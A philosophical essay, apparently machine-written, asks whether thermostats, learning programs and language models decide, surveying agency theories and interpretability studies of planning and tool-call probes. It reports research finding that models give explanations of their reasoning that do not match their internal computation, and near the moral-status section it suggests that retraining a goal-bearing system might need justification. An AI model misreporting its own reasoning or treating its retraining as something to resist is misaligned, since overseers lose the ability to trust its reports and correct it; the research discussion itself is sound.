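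In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig classify agents by how sophisticated they are. Adlam and colleagues use this classification to explain why they exclude the thermostat, a simple reflex agent that applies fixed rules to whatever it senses at the moment. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been is slightly more advanced. A robot taxi that compares routes by time, cost and comfort is a utility-based agent, the type closest to their definition. The thermostat has a reading and a rule, but nothing in it represents how warm the room would be if the heater stayed off. A calculator also fails to meet that definition, because it represents numbers, not its surroundings, and has no alternative actions to compare.

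Adlam and colleagues accept that different fields need different concepts, and they don't claim that the textbook is wrong to call a thermostat an agent. They say their own concept is meant to capture what people do when they deliberate, so the thermostat's exclusion is partly a result of what they chose to study. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that feedback alone also fails to explain which of several possible targets becomes active, though it does explain how a system approaches a target once it is active.

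Adlam and colleagues argue that a table of the best action for every situation couldn't replace a model, because it would be far too large in any complex environment and of little use for a new goal. They cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that any system capable of long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment. Success across enough different tasks is therefore evidence of a model, although having a model isn't the same as using it to compare actions.

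This test comes closer than the first two to Moor's broad sense of deciding, because it requires comparing options. But Adlam and colleagues claim a sharp distinction only for quantum systems, where evaluating more than one action requires copying and evaluating a single action doesn't. They concede that elsewhere the distinction "comes in degrees", because even a system with a model relies on similarities to past cases. The learning controller predicts the room's temperature for both settings, compares the results and acts on the better one. Even this simple system meets all three conditions if two averages amount to a model of the world.

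### Whether the system's own rule changes

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by what they do to their input. In its notation, I is the input, R is the response and ε is random noise.

In a Class I system,

R = αI + ε

so the response is the input made larger or smaller. The factor α can drift over time, but it doesn't depend on the input. In a Class II system,

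R = T[I] + ε

where T is a fixed transformation, which may depend on a stored state and may lose information. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes as a result of the system's earlier responses:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

where G is the rule for updating T. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are.

The researchers simulated one system of each class: a "thermostatic switch", an ideal memristor, and a memristor with an added mechanism that adjusts its own sensitivity. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it. They fed regularly varying signals into all three systems and plotted output against input. A loop in the plot means that the output depends on the past as well as the present. They also measured how strongly the output followed the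 input, in windows of about four seconds, and how far it lagged behind.

The switch produced no loop and no lag, and its response stayed equally strong throughout. The ideal memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, with a small lag that didn't grow. The self-adjusting memristor's loop gradually shifted, its lag increased, and its response strengthened as the signal sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second.

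We can learn little about thermostats from these results, because a timer operates the simulated switch whatever the input is. Kagan and colleagues also classify real thermostats inconsistently. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use the two names for the same thing. By their measure, a household thermostat with a gap between its switching points belongs in Class II, because at 20 °C its output depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling. The calculator also belongs in Class II, because its transformation loses information. Nobody can tell from a display of 391 whether the user entered 17 × 23 or 1 × 391. Neither device reaches Class III, but the learning controller does, because the results of its past outputs change its rule.

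Class III isn't sufficient for agency, at least as most people use the word. The self-adjusting memristor is in Class III, but it adjusts its sensitivity without pursuing any goal in its surroundings. Class III may not be necessary either. If someone fixes the weights of Samuel's program so that it can no longer learn, it applies the same transformation to every position, which puts it in Class II however many moves ahead it looks. But it still compares moves and selects one because of the comparison. Anyone who thinks this program decides must either reject Class III as a requirement for agency or accept that something can decide without being an agent.

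### Where to draw the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement can show whether a system is an agent independently of the observer's choices. In their account, an agent must have a boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and be able to adapt in pursuit of that goal. An observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system has each property, and Abel and colleagues call these choices together a reference frame.

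A thermostat's boundary could go around the control unit, the unit and heater, or the whole arrangement including its designers. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their test depends on which variables the observer includes. Their example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the observer includes all three, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings its goal. If she leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer the decision. If she leaves out only the readings, it labels the thermometer the goal.

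Goals are even easier to find. Abel and colleagues say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be understood as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is also consistent with complete indifference, because a system that values every outcome equally has no reason to do one thing rather than another. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to pick out the meaningful goals.

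Whether a system adapts also depends on the frame. A thermostat gives different outputs at 19 °C and 21 °C, so in one sense it adapts, but the rule connecting temperatures to outputs never changes. Likewise, the rewiring changes the learning controller's averages and therefore its response to 19.4 °C, but the procedure that updates the averages and compares the predictions stays the same. If that whole procedure is the controller's policy, its policy is fixed too.

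Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof to later work. But even if Abel and colleagues are right, agents and devices can still differ in kind. Whether a train passenger is moving depends on whether we measure her position against the train or the track, but once we have chosen, the answer doesn't depend on us.

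Suppose we draw the boundary around the control unit, take a room at 20 °C as the goal, and count only a change in the response to a given temperature as adaptation. The learning controller then adapts to the rewired heater, and the thermostat doesn't. This is a difference in kind, because one has a property that the other lacks altogether. Frame-dependence doesn't remove this difference, but it does mean that we have to specify a frame before we can say that thermostats are not agents.

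Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong when the observer has a practical question. A householder who wants to know whether her thermostat will cope with a rewired heater has good reason to leave its designers out of the frame, while an inspector investigating why a whole batch came wired backwards has good reason to include them. Someone who asks only whether a thermostat is really an agent has given no such reason to choose one frame over another.

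Comparisons between machines can be more stable across frames than separate verdicts on each machine. Both the thermostat and the learning controller adapt to the rewiring if the system is taken to include the designers, and neither adapts if a policy is defined as the whole procedure. The thermostat does not adapt in any of these frames unless the learning controller does too.

The table leaves out designers and programmers. In it, adaptation means a change in the response to the same reading or position. The checkers program fails the adaptation test because its weights are fixed, and it would play the same way even if the rules changed so that a player won by losing all their pieces. It passes the structure test if we let it treat the opponent's best reply as certain.

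| Test | Calculator | Thermostat | Learning controller | Checkers program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation: the policy changes when actions have different effects | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compression: a goal gives the shorter description | No | Borderline | Borderline before the rewiring, yes after it | Probably, if it plays well | Usually |
| Structure: a model, a comparison of actions and reliable selection | No | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
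| Hierarchy: the system reaches Class III, as an agent must | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

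## Having goals of one's own

The learning controller changes its behaviour when the heater starts to cool the room, but it goes on aiming for 20 °C because a householder chose that figure. Many people think this is why such a machine decides nothing. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues along these lines that agency requires an intention of one's own, while AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. Applied to the thermostat, the argument runs:

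1. A decision serves a goal of the decider's own.
2. The only goal that a thermostat serves is someone else's.
3. Therefore, the thermostat does not decide.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to question. One objection to the first is that people often decide on behalf of others. A woman who has to decide whether surgeons should operate on her unconscious brother, for example, may try to go by what he would want, even where she would want something else for herself. A defender of the premise can plausibly reply that she has made his goal her own, but must then explain why a thermostat doesn't make 20 °C its own goal when someone turns the dial.

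The second premise is ambiguous. Someone else did supply the set value, but a goal can come from one person and belong to another. A pupil may get the ambition to be a pianist from her teacher, and it is still her ambition.

Rehak adds that manufacturers adjust a system when it fails to serve its purpose, which emphasises that it is a tool. But managers also correct employees whose work doesn't suit the firm, and those employees still make decisions. Both premises therefore depend on what makes a goal one's own.

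### Learning what to do

In "Explaining Behavior" (1988), Dretske looks for the answer in how a system came to be wired as it is. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain his view with a thermostat that someone has connected to a garage door. On a warm day, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, and the door opens. This triggering cause explains why the door opens then, but not why the thermostat is connected to the door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the owner found that an open door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out, or did it as a joke. Dretske calls the cause of the wiring a structuring cause.

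In an ordinary thermostat, an engineer connected the strip to the heater because the strip's bend indicates the temperature. So the structuring cause includes what the strip indicates, but only through the engineer's beliefs and aims.

Dretske contrasts this with a rat in a cage that has a light and a lever. Some state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on, but at first it has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. It gets nothing for pressing when the light is off. After enough repetitions, the brain state starts to cause pressing because it indicates the light, without anyone having wired that connection. For Dretske, the state now has the function of indicating the light and counts as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one.

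This makes the connection between light and lever the rat's own, but not its interest in food. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that, on Dretske's account, behaviour requires a motivational state, or desire, as well as a belief. The rat learned how to get food but didn't learn to want it. Lockery and Stich consider the account useful for animal psychology but a poor model of human thought.

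Dennett asked why Dretske requires the connection to come from learning and not from evolution or design. An easy answer is that without this requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) finds that answer unsatisfying but accepts the requirement. His own objection is that Dretske's account counts too many things as agents.

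His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, the network assigned a probability to each category, and the training procedure compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network's parameters. Some pattern of activity inside the network came to occur with pictures of pandas and, because it did, came to cause the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

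Butlin thinks the difference lies in whether a system learns to use the effects of its outputs. AlexNet's answer to one image makes no difference to which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program's actions affect the situations it meets later, and it receives a numerical reward without being told the correct action. His main example, which he calls DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of the error

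R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose that a player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a room containing a chest worth 10. (The game and its figures are invented.) All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. At first it tries actions at random. The first time it takes the key, the error is 0 and nothing changes. When it then opens the chest, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it takes the key, the error is

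0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5

and the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1. The program now rates the key above the coin, although taking the key has never scored a point.

On Butlin's view, a system is an agent, and has goals, if it came to produce its outputs through learning that is sensitive to how one action makes later rewards possible. A part can have a function without a goal. The heart's function is to pump blood, but it doesn't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin (2023) goes further for programs that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead, and says we can reasonably describe them as acting for reasons.

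Because this account depends on a system's history, it sometimes conflicts with tests for agency based on what the system does or would do. If engineers stop DQN's learning after training, Butlin still counts it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues generally don't, because its policy would no longer change. Butlin denies that a second program would be an agent if it played identically to DQN but had learned to copy its moves from labelled examples.

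He accepts the same result for people, holding that a perfect replica of an adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. This is hard to believe as a claim about deciding, because the replica could compare two jobs, form an intention to take one, and write a letter of acceptance. Nobody would have taught it to want a good job, but it would still have settled what to do.

### Keeping oneself going

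Neither the rat nor DQN learned its most basic goal. A biological approach tries to explain where such goals come from. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate this activity by its own norms.

They test the three conditions on four cases. A gas in a container isn't an individual, since only the container holds it together. A kitten is an individual, and being warm is good for it, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the source of the activity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm of hers. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

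The second condition can't simply be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. It also can't depend only on what happens during a movement. Someone who dives into the sea falls in much the same way as someone who slips off the cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues write the difference as

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

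Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and its surroundings alike. In the third, the agent's own state changes one of those conditions during some period T. The diver, for example, uses her muscles to leave the ledge, and then gravity pulls her down.

A bacterium's norms come from its need to keep rebuilding itself. It consists of chemical processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. Some conditions let these processes continue and others don't, so there is something the bacterium ought to do for its own sake, whether or not anyone is watching. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends this idea from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

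The thermostat can turn a heater on, but it fails the other two conditions. It would last as long in a room at 15 °C as in one at 20 °C. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low comes a little closer, because it acts to keep itself running. But its parts don't produce or repair one another, and it can lie in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and then start again. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. This also excludes DQN, whose continued existence doesn't depend on whether it loses a game.

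A person who gives a kidney to a stranger has a goal that does nothing for her own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this, because they hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Habits, or a person's sense of who she is, can also sustain themselves and bring their own norms. But a smoker's habit sustains itself too, and she may badly want to quit. If the habit supplies a norm, it isn't clearly hers. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, holds that understanding human agency requires distinguishing inclination from commitment. The smoker is inclined to light a cigarette and committed to giving up. A theory on which goals come from self-maintenance has trouble explaining why the goal of giving up is more fully her own.

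### Caring how things turn out

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith developed the complaint in "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence" (2019), which separates reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation, which machines often do extremely well. Judgment requires a commitment to the world itself, so whoever judges must care whether a representation fits what it represents.

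Suppose a hospital program calculates a child's dose from her weight, and someone has entered her weight in pounds instead of kilograms. The program does the sum correctly, but the dose is more than twice what it should be. A nurse who cares about the child may look at her, see that the dose is wrong and stop. A programmer could add a warning for weights that are unlikely at the child's age, but it would catch only the kind of mistake someone had foreseen. Smith thinks that one has to care about the child, and not just about the number entered, to be ready for mistakes no one foresaw.

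Whether a machine could care depends on what caring is. If caring is a feeling, a machine would again need to be conscious. If it is a readiness to check, to notice what doesn't fit and to give up a convenient answer, a machine could have some of it. Smith doesn't claim that judgment is impossible for every future machine.

Caring is better evidence that someone decided well than that they decided at all. An official who refuses an application without caring whether the form is accurate has still decided to refuse it. We blame him for deciding carelessly, which would make no sense if not caring meant he hadn't decided.

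### A bacterium, a thermostat, a game player and an employee

The thermostat in this table learns its set temperature from the household. If people turn the dial to 17 °C at eleven every night and to 21 °C at half past six every morning, after a few weeks it makes these changes automatically. The employee is a clerk whose manager has told her to refuse every application that arrives after Friday.

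| What makes a goal one's own | Bacterium | Thermostat that learns its setting | Trained game player | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned use of what an inner state indicates (Dretske) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from the later effects of one's actions (Butlin) | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norms from keeping oneself going (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
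| Caring how things turn out (Haugeland, Smith) | No | No | No | If she cares |

The bacterium and the game player get opposite results in the first three rows. Swimming towards food helps the bacterium stay alive, but evolution connected its sensors to its means of swimming. The game player learned for itself that the key is worth taking, but programmers chose the score it pursues. Dretske might have disagreed with the "yes" for the game player. According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent because intelligence has to come from learning, which seems to assume that a manufactured system cannot learn.

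The thermostat passes Dretske's test for the same reason AlexNet does. Each time someone turns the dial, the thermostat gets the correct setting for that hour, just as AlexNet gets the correct category for an image from its label. This is a strange case of having a goal of one's own, because the more the thermostat learns, the more closely its setting matches what the household wants.

The clerk clearly has goals of her own, but it is less clear whether her refusals serve one of them. She may think the deadline is silly. Barandiaran and colleagues say that even if social norms come from outside, it is the individual who internalises them, acts on them, and succeeds or fails. She might also obey the rule without internalising it, because she wants to keep her job. The manager's goal is then a means to hers. The thermostat has no further goal that keeping the room at 20 °C could serve.

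This explains how someone can decide to carry out an order, but it can't explain ownership in general. The clerk wants the job for the money and the money for her family, and eventually she reaches something she wants for no further reason.

The philosopher Leonard Dung gives each system a profile instead of a single yes or no. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, and how well it can affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. A game-playing program can then rank above a bacterium in planning but below it in autonomy. Such a profile describes the cases better than a single verdict would, but it leaves open how much autonomy deciding requires. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) suggests that deciding may require none. It bases its definition of agency on the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, and the definition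 includes both artificial and natural systems.

### Goals from evolution and upbringing

People didn't choose their most basic goals either. Evolution gave them hunger and a fear of falling, and parents and teachers supplied much of the rest. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, then people have none, and by the first premise they never decide anything.

Dennett illustrates this reply with a story about someone who wants to see the 25th century. She builds a robot to keep her frozen and safe inside it until 2401. Because she will be unconscious, the robot must be able to find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans. All its goals derive from hers. But on a familiar view in biology, people are machines that natural selection has shaped to preserve their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals aren't real because they derive from something else, ours aren't real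 for the same reason.

The two cases differ in that the sleeper wanted to survive before the robot did, while genes never wanted anything. Hunger has a cause outside the person who feels it, but it was not someone else's goal first. A defender of the second premise can therefore say that our goals came from evolution, which had no goals of its own to pass on.

Upbringing is harder to set aside, because parents do have goals for their children. A father might want his daughter to be a doctor, and she might grow up wanting it too. If he later changes his mind, her ambition doesn't automatically change with his, whereas a thermostat's set value changes as soon as a householder turns the dial.

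A goal must do more than resist outside change to be one's own, since a thermostat's setting also resists change when its dial jams. The daughter keeps her ambition because she can weigh her father's new opinion against what she knows about medicine and herself, though he might also persuade her. If a surgeon altered her brain overnight so that she woke up wanting to sell insurance, we would doubt, at least at first, that this goal was her own, because the change bypassed everything else she cared about.

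Training a game player resembles the surgeon's method more than the father's. Programmers trained DQN separately on each Atari game, and it lost the ability to play one when they trained it on another. It never compared the two games or had any reason to prefer the first. The robot in Dennett's story might be different, because after two centuries of making plans it could have enough other goals to weigh its mission against.

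The argument that a thermostat doesn't decide fails if it relies only on where the set value came from. A better argument is that the thermostat has no stake in the temperature and can't assess its goal. That is true, and it supports the view that 20 °C isn't the thermostat's own goal. But deciding probably doesn't require the ability to assess one's goals. A cat on a wall can't ask itself whether it should want the bird in the next garden, yet it may well decide whether to jump.

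Deciding may not require a stake in the outcome either. The woman deciding about her brother's operation doesn't have to gain or lose by it, and a referee shouldn't gain or lose by a call. Samuel's checkers program has no stake in winning and cannot question the goal, but it still decides in Moor's broad sense. Anyone who says it doesn't decide has to use a stricter sense and give a reason for using it.

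### Whether agency gives a system moral status

Having goals of one's own may matter morally even if it isn't needed for deciding. In "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Butlin, describe how an AI system might deserve moral consideration for its own sake through either consciousness or robust agency. Robust agency demands much more than the minimal kind that a bacterium or DQN might have. It involves at least something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and in stronger forms the system can also reflect on them and endorse or reject them.

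Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will have robust agency before long, though they don't claim that any existing system does. They also argue that nobody knows whether robust agency is enough for moral status without consciousness. Since it might be, they recommend that AI companies start to assess their systems and prepare policies for them. They also warn against the opposite error of giving machines resources that people and animals need.

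The usual opposing view, which Peter Singer popularized in the 1970s, is that only something that can suffer or feel enjoyment has interests. A stone has no interests because nothing we do to it, such as kicking it along a road, can affect its welfare. On this view, a machine that could plan for decades and revise its own goals would still have no interests if it felt nothing.

A supporter of the agency view can reply that some harms don't depend on feeling. If a man breaks a promise to his dying friend and she never finds out, he seems to have wronged her even though she suffers nothing. But the friend was someone who could suffer, so the example doesn't show that a being which never felt anything could be wronged. An example that would show this is hard to find, because everything we confidently regard as capable of assessing its own goals is also conscious.

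Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that work on the welfare of AI models was premature and dangerous, partly because it would encourage people to believe that the models are conscious. That risk is a reason for researchers to present their findings carefully, but it doesn't bear on whether agency can be a basis for moral status.

If a machine can have goals of its own, changing them would sometimes need a justification. Turning a thermostat's dial needs none, but people retraining a system that could compare its present goal with a new one and reject the new one might have to consider what the system could lose.

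## Whether language models decide

"Language model" can mean the bare model that predicts tokens, the assistant that developers build from it, or that assistant running in a loop with tools. Deciding may require comparing options, settling a question, having preferences or acting on the world, and a system could meet some of these conditions without the others.

### "Just" a next-word predictor

People often dismiss the question by saying that a language model just predicts the next word, which Cappelen and Dever (2025) call a fallacy in *Going Whole Hog*. A model does predict the next word, but it doesn't follow that it does nothing else. Similarly, Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is also worth a hundred dollars.

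A more careful sceptic could add that next-word prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has granted that the system does these things, and if it doesn't, he has assumed his conclusion. The first half of this reply doesn't follow, because a sceptic could explain why a model seems to understand without granting that it does, just as someone can explain how a conjuror seems to saw a woman in half without granting that he does. But the sceptic would have to give that explanation in detail, and as far as Cappelen and Dever know, nobody can.

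*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which treats the task that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. A system that outputs one token at a time may or may not compare options, just as a machine that outputs one checkers move at a time may or may not compare moves.

### A rhyme selected before the line

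Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or selected the rhyme first and written towards it.

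Researchers trained a second network to imitate a language model's calculations using 30 million "features". Each feature tends to be active for something a person can recognise, such as the word "rabbit" or a particular rhyme. The researchers traced which features contributed to the output, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model often ended the line with "habit" and used different words to get there, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, adding "green" affected the last word only when they added it at the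 line break.

The model therefore had more than one option, and the one it selected shaped the words that followed. It is less clear whether it evaluated them. The word "carrot" in the first line presumably favoured "rabbit", but Lindsey and colleagues don't identify a step in which the model compares how well each word would suit the poem. The features for one word may simply have become more active than those for the other. Samuel's checkers program also just gives each move a number and picks the best, but its numbers measure how good a position is for winning. We would need evidence that the activity of the model's features measures how well a word suits the poem before we could call its selection an evaluation.

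Lindsey and colleagues say their examples are success cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't publish the model.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "light", and did the same for lines that rhyme with "sing". They then added one and a half times the difference between the two averages to the model's activity at a single token. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden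 light".

This result alone doesn't show planning, because the token might only store the rhyme sound, which the model could look up when it reaches the last word. In the model that Maar and colleagues studied most closely, two components do keep reading from the end of the first line, and they mostly affect the output near the end of the second line.

Maar and colleagues also tested the words before the rhyme. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second line, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every". They had the model finish the line without telling it that the line came from a poem. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words had been leading up to it. In another test, the researchers pushed the models towards answering a question with "heart" instead of "eye". All 23 models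 then used "an" less and "a" more, although the article comes before the noun.

Selecting a word in advance is common and doesn't require a large model, so it is only limited evidence about deciding. English speakers say "an" because "eye" is coming, but few would say they had decided on the article.

Advice about a job would require the model to combine several facts. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case of this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had used an intermediate result without writing it down. A model might weigh a salary against a long commute in a similar way, but neither study traced such a comparison.

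### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also add, though not the way a calculator chip does. Lindsey and colleagues found that it adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Nobody designed this method, and the model uses parts of it even when it hasn't been asked for a sum. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 also becomes active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of that volume, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

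When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The features behind its answer were the same as before. The researchers explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

An assistant that says it weighed a job's salary against its commute may be giving the kind of explanation people give, whatever happened inside it. Its reports are therefore poor evidence that it decides, but their unreliability isn't evidence against it, since people also misreport the reasons for their decisions.

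### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

Deciding what to do means settling an open question. Many assistants write out reasoning before they act, which looks like deliberation but is closer to justification if the model has already settled the question. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple program trained to predict something about a model's output from its internal activity.

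Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 50%. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes scored over 90% for both models on both sets of tasks, and over 95% in three of the four combinations. The scores fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 100% by its end. The first and last predictions agreed in over 80% of cases.

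The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a request can make the action obvious. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Anyone who read the request could predict that the model probably wouldn't call the tool. The probe might be detecting how well the tools fit the request rather than a decision. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right apparatus, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents or understands it.

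Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried changing the model's internal state. They calculated its average state before reasoning in cases where it went on to call a tool (μ₊) and in cases where it didn't (μ₋). They then added a multiple of the difference to its state h:

h′ = h + α × (μ₊ − μ₋)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how often the strongest push changed the action when the models reasoned first, with 100 cases in each direction.

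| Model | Tasks | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push based on an unrelated distinction changed no actions, so disturbing the model isn't enough by itself to produce the effect. In the "Baby Shark" case, the pushed model reasoned that the user might want the volume set, and set it to 100. On the When2Call tasks, the push towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's actions when it reasoned first and 29% when it didn't.

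But the researchers kept steering the model along this internal direction while it wrote its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the action, but not that the model's state before the first token was enough to determine it.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes models that keep writing out reasoning after a probe can already read a confident answer from their internal activity. This confidence does not appear in the written reasoning. The paper calls such reasoning performative and uses the probe to stop the model early and save tokens.

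Also, a probe that seems to detect a model's final answer may be detecting only the next word. A model reasoning about several candidates has to name them, and just before it names one, its internal state must contain what it needs to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used logic puzzles to separate the next name from the final answer. They took readings just before a model first named a wrong candidate, and before it had mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to predict the upcoming name and another to predict the final answer.

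With the model Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, where guessing would score 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, where guessing would score 18.6%. After subtracting the guessing rates, the gap between them is

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the model's conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

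Han and colleagues also report a contrary result from a different model, Qwen3-8B. When it reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, its final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe had all changed, so the researchers don't know which change reversed the result. *Why2Speak* (2026) took readings at four points in a model's reasoning and found that the model's decision formed late, not gradually.

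So written reasoning is probably closer to deliberation in some cases than in others. On the logic puzzles, the model Llama-3.1-8B scored no better than chance when it answered directly, and 51% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The writing seems to have helped it reach an answer it didn't already have. On an easy question, the model may be explaining an answer it already had, as someone might explain at length why she won't lend money to a man who never repays it.

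Even when a probe can predict a model's action, the decision may still be open, as it can be for a person whose decision others can predict. Predictability matters less than whether different considerations along the way would have changed the result. In the tool experiments, the probe's first and last readings disagreed in up to a fifth of cases, either because the first reading was wrong or because the model's choice changed during reasoning.

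### Twenty questions

An assistant can also seem to have settled something when it hasn't. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrate this in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the assistant to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and answer accordingly, but the assistant may never pick one. When the user gives up, it generates an object that fits all its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates that reply, the object may be different.

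On the role-play account, an assistant plays a helpful character, and at any point in a conversation, many versions of that character fit what it has written so far. Sampling gradually narrows them down. When the assistant writes "I've decided on an object", the line suits its character, as "The play's the thing" suits Hamlet. An actor who speaks Hamlet's lines doesn't decide to test the king's guilt, but he does have intentions of his own, such as finishing the performance. The role-play account doesn't require anyone with intentions to be playing the assistant.

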